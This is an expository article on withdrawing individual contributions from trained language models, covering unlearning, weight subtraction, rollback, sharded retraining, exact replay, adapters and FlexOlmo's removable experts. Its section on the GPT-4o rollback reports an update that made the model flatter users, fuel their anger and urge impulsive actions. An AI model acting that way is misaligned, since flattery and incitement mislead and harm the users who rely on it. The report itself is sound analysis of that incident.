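Web text has little to do with invented authors, so training on it may have left the earlier change largely as it was. In *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*, an article from the research institute TRAILS, project leader Soheil Feizi says that "the model's own development history contains all the information we need to fix it". If the later training concerns the same people or subjects as the contribution, that history has to include the later training too.

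### The experiment with planted secrets

Sweeney trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and a Llama model with 1 billion. Each model learned a public skill, then learned 64 random secrets attached to named entities, and then learned to refuse questions about those entities. All three stages changed the same LoRA weights, so unloading the adapter would have removed what all three had taught. Sweeney also ran the safety stage on a copy that had never learned the secrets, so he could compare his edits with a retraining reference. Yu and colleagues had no such reference in their study of training order.

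In each of 20 trials per model, he tried 24 combinations of *λ* and *γ*. A combination qualified if the edited model kept at least 90% of its skill, preferred refusing in at least 99% of the validation cases, and could barely tell the secrets from decoys. For the last criterion, he compared the probability of each true secret with those of 31 decoys. The secret could rank above a decoy at most 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Without consulting the reference, he then chose the qualifying combination that strengthened refusals most.

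His main measure, refusal closure, is the fraction by which an edit shrinks the gap in refusal strength between the model in use and the reference. An edit that closes the gap completely scores 1, one that leaves it unchanged scores 0, and one that widens it scores below 0.

| Model | Trials | Gain in refusal closure over plain subtraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 20 | 0.438 | 0.383 to 0.490 |
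| Qwen 1.5B | 20 | 0.347 | 0.273 to 0.435 |
| Llama 1B | 20 | 0.334 | 0.289 to 0.379 |
| Qwen 9B | 11 | 0.283 | 0.174 to 0.433 |

The two-coefficient edit produced stronger refusals than plain subtraction in all 60 trials on the three main models, and in all 11 on the larger one. Both methods left recall of the secrets near chance, so the edit did not weaken forgetting. Groups of four trials shared their data, so the 60 results are weaker evidence than 60 independent trials would be, but the edit also did better on average in all 15 groups. Sweeney then repeated the comparison with new data, adding a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, and the edit did better in all 70 trials.

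In 15 of the 60 main trials, plain subtraction at one or more strengths gave a balance of forgetting and refusing that the new method did not clearly beat.

Gradient ascent did far worse than either. It made the secrets harder to extract but ruined the refusals, with an average refusal closure of −43 on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, which put the edited models about 44 times as far from the reference as the model in use had been. The training also rewarded the models for keeping their skills and general safety behaviour, but changing the balance between these rewards did not help. NPO, the gentler method described in the previous section, averaged −1.33. RMU, which scrambles internal representations, barely changed the refusals and left the secrets easy to detect.

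Sweeney's explanation is that safety training leaves a model at a point where small parameter changes in some directions have little effect on its refusals, but changes in other directions weaken them. The secrets and the refusals concern the same entities, so lowering the probability of a secret can easily move the parameters in a direction that weakens refusals. His proof covers only small changes and does not predict a collapse as large as the one he observed.

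These models are small by current standards, and a single author ran the experiment. He did not test attackers who try to extract the secrets, or models that go through several rounds of safety training.

### Where the gain came from

The first-order formula sets both coefficients to 1, but the selection procedure often chose very different values. In the repeat trials on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, it set *γ* to −0.5 in 13 cases and to 2 in the other seven, the two ends of the range that Sweeney searched. At −0.5, the edit *adds* half the sidecar, whereas the formula subtracts all of it.

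To measure how much the formula contributed, Sweeney restricted the search to equal coefficients, as the first-order argument suggests, and again allowed 24 candidates. The unrestricted search still did better in every trial, by an average of 0.202 on the smaller Qwen model, 0.305 on the larger one and 0.243 on Llama. Subtracting these margins from the gains in the table shows that equal coefficients improved on plain subtraction by about 0.24, 0.04 and 0.09, respectively. The first-order argument therefore accounts for roughly half the gain in the smaller Qwen model and roughly a quarter or less in the other two.

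The remainder came from letting the two coefficients differ. Sweeney attributes it to second-order effects that vary from trial to trial, and does not claim that *γ* is generally positive or negative. That may be right, but he did not compare the sidecar with arbitrary second directions, so it is unclear whether the sidecar itself matters or whether any extra search direction would have helped.

A long later training stage could weaken the first-order argument further. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, used first-order calculations to predict the effect of removing pieces of the training data, and retrained the models to check. Over stretches of 100 steps, the correlations between predicted and actual rankings were typically 0.86 to 0.99. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps on a smaller model, they were 0.17 and 0.22, near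 chance. Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than training from scratch does, so the approximation may stay accurate for longer there. Still, success after one short safety stage is little evidence that the edit would work after months of further training.

### Why not rerun the safety stage?

The extra run starts from *a* − *u*, but starting the same run from *a* would produce the retraining reference itself with the same amount of compute.

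With both coefficients at 1, the edit subtracts half the difference between the model in use and the result of the extra run, which leaves the average of the two models. In the two-weight example, the extra run starts at (−1, 0) and ends at (−0.3, 0.7). Its average with (1.3, 1.3) is (0.5, 1), which is the reference. The deployer has run the safety stage from a point on the far side of *a* to estimate the result of starting at *a*.

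For one contribution and one later stage, a deployer that still has *a* and the safety data should rerun the stage. Sweeney says he wants to revoke the memory without losing the refusals that later training built around it, and to keep the convenience of editing a finished model. Refusals are no reason to avoid a rerun, because the reference has been through the same safety stage and his own experiment treats its refusals as the target. Convenience matters more if the deployer has already tested the deployed model and wants to change it as little as possible, but the edited model also needs new tests, and the deployer has to choose two coefficients for it.

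The case for sidecars might be stronger with many contributors. Ten contributors could withdraw in 1,023 combinations, far too many for a deployer to prepare a retrained model for each one. The deployer could instead prepare ten transported changes and subtract those of the contributors who withdrew. To first order, the effects add up, but the errors would also accumulate, and Sweeney lists withdrawals by several sources as an open problem.

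### When contributors follow one another

The order in which people contribute affects both the finished model and the difficulty of removing any one of them. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which each of two contributors gets one training step of size *η*. The weights after contributor 1 then 2, minus the weights after 2 then 1, are approximately

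*η*²(*H*₂*g*₁ − *H*₁*g*₂)

*g*₁ is the gradient for contributor 1's data, and *H*₂ is the Hessian for contributor 2, a table of how that contributor's gradient changes with the weights. The product *H*₂*g*₁ describes how the later step responds to the earlier one. Subtracting contributor 1's recorded step leaves an error of about *η*²*H*₂*g*₁ if contributor 1 came first, and no error if contributor 1 came last.

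Sweeney used the formula to predict which order of training on two datasets would give a model the lower loss on a third. In instruction tuning, the predictions were right 98.1% of the time after one step on each dataset and 73.1% after 20 steps on each.

Most developers train with algorithms such as AdamW rather than plain gradient steps. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, so an example's effect depends on its position in the sequence. Sweeney (2026) shows in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that this can make the effect of order proportional to the learning rate *η* rather than to the much smaller *η*². In one 16-step calculation, the weight given to a gradient fell from 0.815 in the first position to 0.100 in the last. Anyone who reruns a safety stage or computes a sidecar therefore needs to replay the same examples in the same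 order. Otherwise, the two runs will also differ for reasons unrelated to the contribution.

A deployer also can't calculate the correct edit at the time of the contribution and save it for later. Suppose Carla contributes after Ben, and her training also moves the weight halfway to her target. Only 1.25 of Ana's original 5 now remains. Each new contributor changes the amount to subtract if Ana withdraws.

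A withdrawal also makes the records of later contributors wrong. After the deployer correctly removes Ana's contribution, the weight is 2, all of it from Ben. If Ben then withdraws too and the deployer subtracts the change in his old record, −0.5, the weight becomes 2.5. It should be 0, because no contributions remain.

### From secrets to values

Values are harder to measure than planted secrets. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured a model's value on a topic such as immigration by asking it 50 questions, collecting five answers to each, and estimating how likely the answers were to support, oppose or stay neutral. Removing a value measured this way means restoring the whole pattern of answers that the retraining reference would give.

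Their results also suggest that the first stage of fine-tuning largely set the models' values. Later training on standard sets of preference judgements rarely changed those values much, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. Later training could change them when the researchers built preference data with a clear contrast in values. So a contributor whose principle entered in the first stage can't count on ordinary later training to remove it.

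Subtracting a contribution is hardest to judge when contributors agree. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, trained models to tell odd digits from even ones in coloured images. They then subtracted the task vector for one dataset from a model trained on another. When colour indicated opposite answers in the two datasets, accuracy on the subtracted dataset fell to 5%, while accuracy on the other stayed at 94%. When colour indicated the same answers, the best subtraction strength was zero, because any more would have lowered accuracy on the other dataset too much.

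Zero is also correct by the retraining standard, because that model had never been trained on the second dataset and had learned the shared rule from the first. Similarly, a deployer that keeps subtracting until a widely shared value disappears also removes what other contributors taught.

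## Restoring, retraining or replaying a training run

A deployer can go back to weights from before the contribution instead of editing the current ones. It can redeploy the earlier weights unchanged, train them again without the contribution, or repeat the original run step by step, skipping the contribution. These routes can give stronger guarantees than unlearning or subtraction, but they all depend on what the deployer saved, and some also depend on how it organised the training.

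### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

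The prompt change discouraged the behaviour without altering the weights. The rollback met the earlier-state standard because it restored weights that had never received the update.

Restoring the old version also removed everything else in the update. OpenAI had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, along with work on memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the flattery. OpenAI didn't have to identify the cause before rolling back, but any useful part of the update had to wait for a later one. The company was already testing new fixes when it published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode.

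The loss was small because the update was only days old. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If someone who contributed to the first update had withdrawn after the fifth, restoring the version from before her contribution would have undone all five.

### Reversing an edit to one fact

Some changes to shared weights are so small that reversing them one at a time looks feasible. The editing method ROME replaces a single fact by changing one table of weights in one layer of the model. A related method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can replace many facts at once. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested whether a second edit can reverse the first without restoring any saved weights. For example, they taught a model that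 the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux was English, then used the same method to teach the model that it was French.

On two older models, with 1.5 and 6 billion weights, the second edit made the true answer more probable than the false one again in 98.9% to 99.9% of cases. With ROME, however, about 4 edits in 1,000 ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text, and reversing them sometimes made its predictions even worse. One of these edits changed where the model placed the town of Arthur, from Illinois to California. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged about 28,000 after that edit and 18 million after its reversal.

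The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. The reversal brought back the true answer in every case, but it raised the median perplexity from 2% above the original after the edit to 8% above it.

A reversing edit is a new contribution with the opposite content, so there is no reason to expect it to cancel every effect of the original edit. A deployer that copies the weights ROME changes before making the edit can restore them exactly, as long as no other training has changed them since.

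### Retraining one shard at a time

Retraining from an earlier point keeps the later contributions, but normally means repeating all the training after that point. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a way to organise training so that a deployer has less to repeat.

The deployer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each independently. Within each shard, the deployer adds the data one slice at a time and saves the model before each new slice. The deployed system gives every model the same question and takes a majority vote or averages their predictions. When someone withdraws, the deployer finds the shard and slice that contain her data, loads the model saved just before that slice, and retrains it from there without her data. The other models don't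 need retraining because they weren't trained on her data.

This deletion is exact because the result has the same distribution as SISA training without her data. The retraining reference is therefore also a set of sharded models, not the single model most deployers would otherwise have trained.

With 10 equal shards, one withdrawal requires repeating at most a tenth of a full training run. The saved slices reduce this further, but on average by no more than a third, because the deployer has to repeat all the training after the affected slice.

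Suppose instead that 10 withdrawals arrive together, spread at random over the data. Each has a 0.9 chance of missing a given shard, so the chance that all 10 miss it is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. On average, the withdrawals therefore affect

10 × (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 6.5 shards

The saving has dropped from 90% to 35%. With 30 withdrawals, an average of 9.6 of the 10 shards need retraining, so hardly any saving is left. Bourtoule and colleagues also found that the benefit of sharding disappeared above about three withdrawals per shard.

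With 100 shards, 10 withdrawals would affect less than a tenth of the data, but each model would learn from only a hundredth of it. This may be acceptable on an easy task. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports results for SST-2, a test in which small models classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Going from 5 to 200 shards cut the time to retrain a shard from 195 to 3.5 milliseconds, and accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.6%.

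SISA saves less time and loses more accuracy on harder tasks. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight withdrawals from a set of shopping records 4.6 times as fast as by full retraining, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, where a model has to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, the same setup was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 withdrawals, and the share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on public data closed most of the accuracy gap on a smaller image task, but SISA can't remove anything from that earlier training.

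If the deployer assigns the medical association's several thousand questions to shards at random, every shard will contain some, and withdrawing them will require a full retraining. The deployer should therefore keep each contributor's data in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea, grouping the people most likely to withdraw, and accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warned that this could harm fairness if these people belong to groups that models already treat badly.

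Voting makes this worse for values, because if only one of ten models has learned the association's refusals, the other nine will outvote it. Averaging the models' probabilities instead helps only a little. If the association's model refuses a question with probability 90% and the others with probability 10%, the average is 18%. An arrangement that makes a contribution easy to withdraw can therefore give it little influence before it is withdrawn.

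*DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes SISA as impractical for language models because the deployer has to store many models and run all of them for every answer. Ren and colleagues point out that using fewer shards eases this problem but increases the computation needed for each withdrawal. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a variant that uses fewer resources by training small add-on weights for the shards instead of whole models.

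### Replaying a run with gaps in it

A deployer with a single model can also delete a contribution exactly if it can repeat the training exactly. Ordinary training doesn't repeat exactly, partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total stays 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, add thousands of numbers in an order that can vary from run to run. Each training update builds on the result of the previous one, so the small differences carry forward.

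In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a system that controls these sources of variation. Before training, the program writes down which examples will go into each small batch and in what order. During training, it logs a 32-byte record for every batch, containing the random seed, the learning rate, the number of the update the batch belongs to, and codes for checking the examples and detecting damage to the file. A separate list identifies every example in order. The deployer must also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimizer's state, such as AdamW's running averages.

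When a contributor withdraws, the program finds the first update that used her data and loads the latest checkpoint from before it. It copies the training data without her examples and then follows the original training plan. Wherever the plan includes one of her examples, the program inserts a dummy text with zero weight, so the model learns nothing from it. Everyone else's examples keep their places, seeds and learning rates. The loss has to be a sum over the batch, because removing an example from an average would change the weight of the others. If an update has no data left, the program skips it.

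X calls the result state-exact if every number in the weights and the optimizer's state matches the reference bit for bit. The optimizer's state matters because two models with equal weights but different running averages would diverge as soon as training resumed. The reference was a second run from the same checkpoint, with the same gaps but the full data still in storage. Both runs used largely the same code, so a bug in that code could have gone undetected in the comparison.

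Every number matched in all tests on three models from the open Pythia and Llama families. The table gives the resources needed to remove examples scattered at random through the Pythia runs and to remove a tenth of the invented authors' data from Llama.

| Model | Examples withdrawn | Original run | Replay | Log and list | One checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1,013 of 20,256 | 370 s | 311 s | 1.3 MB | 0.65 GB |
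| Pythia 2.8B | 1,013 of 20,256 | 3,183 s | 3,136 s | 4.1 MB | 11.1 GB |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 | 1,723 s | 1,715 s | 0.96 MB | 4.9 GB |

The log is at most 0.2% of the size of one checkpoint. The main drawback of a replay is the time it takes. On the two larger models, a replay took nearly as long as the original run because the withdrawn examples first appeared near the beginning of training.

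If *m* withdrawn examples lie at random places in a run, the first comes on average about 1/(*m* + 1) of the way through, and the deployer has to repeat everything after it. On average, that means repeating half the run for one withdrawn example and 95% of it for 20. Examples that came late require much less repetition. When X withdrew 1% of the examples from a late part of the Pythia 160M run, the replay covered only 41% of the updates. Replay is therefore most useful for late contributions, which Yu and colleagues also found slowest to unlearn by further training.

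Whether the final weights match exactly also depends on how the deployer treats the gaps. In four tests on the smallest model, X also closed the gaps by moving the remaining examples forward into new batches, and the final weights differed from the reference every time. Closing the gaps is closer to what would have happened if the contributor had never taken part, since the deployer would not have reserved places for data it didn't have. Leaving them open has the advantage of changing nothing else in the plan. Both are fair readings of "the same training without the contribution", so the deployer should say which it means before it promises an exact result.

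### From one GPU to many

All of X's runs used a single GPU with fixed software and settings. The equality might not hold with a different type of GPU, a new version of a software library, or work divided among several GPUs, which large models require.

Other researchers have made progress on repeating large runs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run that uses data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs, so an auditor can replay the cluster's work on one device. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses how to get identical results across platforms when training with 4-bit numbers. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), several groups of machines train separately, and a coordinator merges their updates as soon as enough have arrived. The groups included in each merge depend on network delays and breakdowns, so the coordinator records what happened, and the machines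 can later follow this record to reproduce the run bit for bit.

Making training repeatable can slow it down. *DASH* (2026) reports that fixing the order of additions lowers training throughput by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling method recovers part of the loss by speeding up the affected step by up to 1.28 times. The deployer has to accept this slowdown on every run, even if nobody ever withdraws a contribution.

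Training on preference judgements adds a complication, because the model often writes answers during training and learns from their scores. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that makes both the writing and the training repeatable but reduces the speed of writing by about 34%. Even so, a model without the contribution will probably write different answers, and the old scores don't apply to them. The deployer can rerun an automatic grader on the new answers, but if people gave the original scores, somebody has to judge the new answers.

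### Old checkpoints without a log

Many developers have old checkpoints but no log detailed enough for a replay. They can still use Rezaei and colleagues' method from the previous section, which estimates a contribution's effect from an old checkpoint and subtracts it from the current model.

The checkpoint can come from long before the data to be removed. Rezaei and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on documents containing false statements about well-known people and things. Its accuracy on questions about these subjects fell to 37.6%, compared with 49.8% for a model that had not seen the documents. Their method raised accuracy to 47.8% with the checkpoint from immediately before the documents, and to 45.7% with one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier.

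Old checkpoints worked less well for removing facts about invented authors. With the oldest checkpoint, the model kept its knowledge of the other authors on only 64% of questions, compared with 82% with the most recent. The researchers suggest that false statements leave a more distinctive trace in the weights, which makes them easier to subtract. A value that most other contributors share would presumably leave a faint trace. The method is approximate, so a deployer that uses it can't promise a contributor that nothing of their contribution remains.

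### What the deployer has to decide before training

A deployer can't add any of these guarantees after training on a contribution. To restore an earlier state, it must have saved a copy before the contribution. For the larger Pythia model, saving a copy before each of 100 contributions would take about 1.1 terabytes. Sharding requires deciding whose data go into which shard before any model is trained on them. Replay requires a log that starts no later than the contribution, and the hardware and software must remain available for as long as people may withdraw.

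To retrain or replay, the deployer must also keep everyone else's data for the same period. It can't promise Ana an exact withdrawal and also promise Ben that it will delete his examples as soon as training ends. After a replay, it has to replace every checkpoint saved since Ana's contribution, because the old ones still contain what the model learned from her. X tested only one withdrawal per run, so it is unknown how well the system works after several in a row.

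Exact deletion can also expose the data of people who stay. In the earlier example of refusal thresholds, Ana's withdrawal raises the model's threshold from 3 to 5, and anyone who notices learns what Ben said. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few data points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset just by requesting deletions, if the deployer matches perfect retraining each time. They propose a definition of deletion that protects the remaining data, and show that it still permits sums and statistical learning.

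The contributor also has to trust that the retraining happened, unless the deployer can prove it cryptographically. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest provider, and X's log does not protect against an operator who replaces both a file and its recorded checksum.

Even an honest replay covers only the training recorded in the log. X started from Pythia and Llama models trained by other organisations, and logged only the training he added. If the medical association had also published its guidance on its website, the base model may already have been trained on it. A replay without the association's questions would match its reference bit for bit and still contain whatever the base model had learned from the website.

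## Separate modules: adapters and FlexOlmo's removable experts

Unlearning, subtraction and replay all start from weights that several contributors have changed. A deployer can avoid this by training each contribution into its own extra weights and leaving the base model unchanged. Revoking a contribution then only requires deleting a file. This can remove the contribution exactly and with almost no work, but whether it does depends on how the deployer has trained and run the model since the contribution arrived.

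### How LoRA works

LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, trains two thin tables, *A* and *B*, beside a frozen table of weights *W*. An input *x* then produces

*Wx* + *BAx*

which is the same as multiplying *x* by *W* + *BA*. Developers usually also multiply *BA* by a fixed scaling factor. As *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) points out, this scaled product is exactly the difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights.

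In the earlier example, where *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, *A* reduces the 4,096 numbers in *x* to 8, and *B* expands those 8 back to 4,096. *A* and *B* each hold 8 × 4,096 weights, together about 0.4% as many as *W*. At rank 64, the share is about 3%.

To unload the adapter, the deployer stops computing *BAx*, and has nothing to restore or estimate.

### When unloading is exact

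Suppose the deployer unloads Ana's adapter and tells her that the model is now what it would have been without her. This is true if the base model stayed frozen, her adapter learned only from her data, nobody trained anything else while her adapter was attached, and the deployer never merged it into the base. Under these conditions, her training changed neither the base model nor the other modules, and unloading her adapter leaves exactly those parts.

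Developers sometimes train part of the base model together with an adapter, for instance so the model can learn new symbols. Unloading the adapter leaves the changes to the base in place. If Ana's training moved the single weight in the earlier example by 4 in her adapter and by 1 in the base, unloading her adapter would remove the change of 4 and leave the change of 1.

If Ana shares an adapter with other people, as the three training stages did in Sweeney's experiment, unloading it removes their contributions too. The deployer can instead retrain the shared adapter without Ana's data, which takes much less compute than retraining a whole model.

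Training something else while Ana's adapter is attached causes the same problem as training in sequence on shared weights. Ben's adapter would learn −0.5 instead of 2, so it would push in the wrong direction once Ana's was removed.

### Merging an adapter and subtracting it again

Computing *BAx* separately adds some delay, so deployers often merge the adapter by storing *W* + *BA* as a single table. Documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and tools, recommends merging to eliminate the delay. With exact arithmetic, the deployer could later subtract *BA* to recover *W*, but computers round the weights they store, and many updates are smaller than the rounding.

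Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of an adapter's update is lost to rounding when it is merged into a model with 120 billion weights. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, a change survives rounding only if it is at least half a rounding step, or about 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's size. Only 2.6% of the adapter's changes were that large. Merging lost 66% of the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared changes). The part that survived pointed in a rather different direction from the trained update, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. When they merged the same adapter into a release of the model that uses 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, 93% of the update was lost and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

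They did not measure what happens if the deployer then subtracts the adapter, but we can infer it from the arithmetic. Suppose again that a computer keeps three significant digits.

| Original weight | Adapter's change | After merging | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.12 | 0.001 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| 5.12 | 0.007 | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| 0.0234 | 0.512 | 0.535 | 0.0230 |

The first two weights return to their original values because the second rounding reverses the first. The third permanently loses its last digit because the merged number was too large to leave room for it. Subtracting a merged adapter this way should therefore restore most weights but damage some small ones, so the result would be close to the base model but not identical.

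A deployer can do much worse by subtracting at a higher precision, for instance by loading the adapter with its sign reversed beside the merged weights. The first weight in the table would become 5.119, which reverses a change that the merged model never received. With the BF16 figures from Sandha and colleagues' model, the leftover difference from the base would be

√(1 + 0.34² − 2 × 0.34 × 0.26) ≈ 0.97

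times as long as the original update, and would point mostly the opposite way. A contributor who withdrew a principle about candour might leave behind a model slightly less candid than the base.

Merging also changes how a model behaves before anyone withdraws. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested 51 models on 3,406 prompts, each with its adapter merged and unmerged. Only three models met the paper's standard for equivalence, which required the two versions to give the same answer at least 99% of the time and differ by at most 0.02 on each of three main measures. In *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), ordinary merging into 4-bit weights left accuracy close to that of the base model without the adapter (75.6 against 74.0 in one test and 74.4 against 73.9 in another). A contributor whose adapter was merged this way might have little to withdraw, because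 her contribution hardly took effect.

The deployer can avoid all this by keeping the adapter separate, or at least by saving *W*. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a 4-bit model whose separate adapter took up 42 megabytes and did not measurably slow text generation. Merging the adapter would have kept only 18% of its effect on the model's output scores.

### AdapterSwap: an adapter for each set of documents

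Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) built *AdapterSwap*, an early system for organisations that may lose the right to use some of their documents. They trained one adapter for each of 21 websites, using 1,064,304 pages in total, and repeated this on four open models with about 7 billion weights each. Newer models have since replaced all of these model families.

To choose an adapter for each query, the system first uses a small separate model to turn the query into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its content. A statistical method then shortens the list while keeping the 21 sites as distinct as possible. The system uses a mixture of 21 bell curves, one per adapter, to calculate the likelihood that the query belongs to each site, and loads the most likely adapter. It chose the right one for 69% to 81% of the test pages, depending on the model.

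If a whole site withdraws, the deployer deletes its adapter. If a site withdraws only one page, the deployer retrains the adapter without it. Fleshman and colleagues report that this takes up to 80 times less compute than fine-tuning on all the documents again, presumably for the smallest sites, which held about a hundredth of the pages. They also say the retrained adapter has less than 0.1% as many parameters as the base model, but that can't be right for these adapters, because rank 64 on every linear layer comes to about 2% of a model this size.

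To test removal, they gave each model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half (lower is better).

| Base model | Before removal | After removal and retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.7 | 25.8 | 15-fold |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 15.4 | 11-fold |
| Llama 2 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 6.6-fold |
| Falcon | 2.9 | 13.4 | 4.6-fold |

Each adapter was trained on its pages ten times and could predict them very well. After retraining without them, it no longer could. The scores can't show that no trace of the pages was left, but the method doesn't rely on them, because an adapter trained from the frozen base on the remaining pages is the retraining reference. The guarantee covers only the adapter, and the base models may already have learned from some of the pages because they were public on the web.

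Fleshman and colleagues fitted the part that selects adapters to sample pages from all 21 sites, so it still contains a trace of a site after the deployer deletes that site's adapter. For a strict removal, the deployer would also need to refit the selector without that site's pages, which takes little computing. This is an inference from the design, since the removal test covered only the adapters.

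AdapterSwap lets a deployer withdraw a contribution for some users and keep it for others. When the researchers blocked the relevant adapter, as they would for a user without permission, Falcon's perplexity rose from 4.2 to 16.1. A patients' group could use this to give a hospital's staff, but not the public, access to its contribution.

Selecting one adapter also avoids the dilution that voting causes in SISA. In AdapterSwap, a contribution affects the output only when the system selects its adapter, and then it has its full effect.

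### Measuring how far a model has returned

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, proposes a score for how completely a change has been undone, called the recoverability factor. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one model's output probabilities differ from another's and is zero when they are the same. The factor is

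1 − KL(base, restored) / KL(base, adapted)

If a contribution moves a model to a divergence of 2 from the base and the restoration reduces this to 0.5, the factor is 0.75. A complete return to the base scores 1, and no reduction in divergence scores 0. A restoration that moves the model further from the base would score below 0, although Konduru gives 0 as the minimum. Gradient ascent scored below 0 on Sweeney's similar measure.

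In tests on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, Konduru reports a factor of 1 for unloading an adapter and 0 for changes made directly to the weights. The test design largely guarantees this contrast, because he kept no copy of the original weights when he changed them directly, and so restored nothing. The "restored" model was the adapted model, so the fraction equalled 1 and the factor had to be 0, whatever the change. With a saved copy, the factor would have been 1 there too. An adapter has the advantage that its frozen base already serves as the saved copy.

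Some of the figures are also wrong or inconsistent. Konduru correctly states that his second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693, but his first table lists a value of 9.63. A later table lists the recoverability of direct weight changes as 30%, 40% and 10% on three model sizes, although the text says it was zero throughout.

The definition is still useful, but for models with several contributors, a revocation score should measure the distance to the retraining reference instead of the base. If a deployer has ten adapters loaded and unloads Ana's, the other nine still make the model differ from the base, so Konduru's factor would be below 1 even after a perfect removal. The retraining reference in this case is the base with the other nine adapters.

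### FlexOlmo: an expert for each data owner

In each layer of an ordinary language model, an attention part combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward parts in each layer, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token.

FlexOlmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives each data owner an expert. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. An owner adds a second expert to each layer of this model, starting from a copy of the public one. The owner then trains only the new expert and its part of the router on 50 billion tokens of its own data, while the public expert and the attention parts stay frozen. Experts from different owners can later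 work together because they were all trained alongside the same frozen model. The researchers acted as the owners themselves, using seven datasets that included news, maths, computer code and Reddit posts.

The router holds one row of numbers for each expert. It multiplies each row by the numbers for the current token to get a score, then turns the scores into shares. Suppose the scores are 2 for the news expert, 1 for the public expert and 0 for the maths expert. If the model uses all three, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Without the news expert, the other two get 73% and 27%. The public expert's share is still 2.7 times the maths expert's, as it would be if the news owner had never joined. The full FlexOlmo uses only the four highest-scoring of its eight experts for each token, so when a selected expert is removed, the expert with the next-highest score takes its place.

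To revoke a contribution, the deployer deletes the expert and its router row from every layer. The row must be deleted because it, like the expert, contains information about the data. It starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and *MetaMoE* (2026) objects that sharing the row gives other people access to that average.

Shi and colleagues state that removing the module guarantees complete removal of its data. In a newsletter from Ai2 (2025), chief executive Ali Farhadi says owners could opt out "without any major damage" to the system. When the researchers tested this by removing the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, and its scores on other tasks barely changed. The news score had little room to fall, however, because the public model already scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo, even though the researchers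 had used a classifier to keep news articles out of the public model's training data. The guarantee of complete removal depends on how the researchers trained the experts, and the news score can't confirm it.

The FlexOlmo researchers also tried to extract training data. They gave a model the beginning of each of 10,000 maths documents and counted how often it reproduced the continuation almost word for word. FlexOlmo with its maths expert did so for 0.7% of the documents. The public model, which had not seen any of the maths collection, did so for 0.1%, because some text is easy to guess. After the maths owner withdraws, the rate should therefore fall to 0.1%, not zero.

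### What FlexOlmo's separation costs

The researchers evaluated the full system on 31 tasks, and a smaller version with four collections, including the public one, on 24 tasks.

| Model | Average, full system | Average, smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 | 36.9 |
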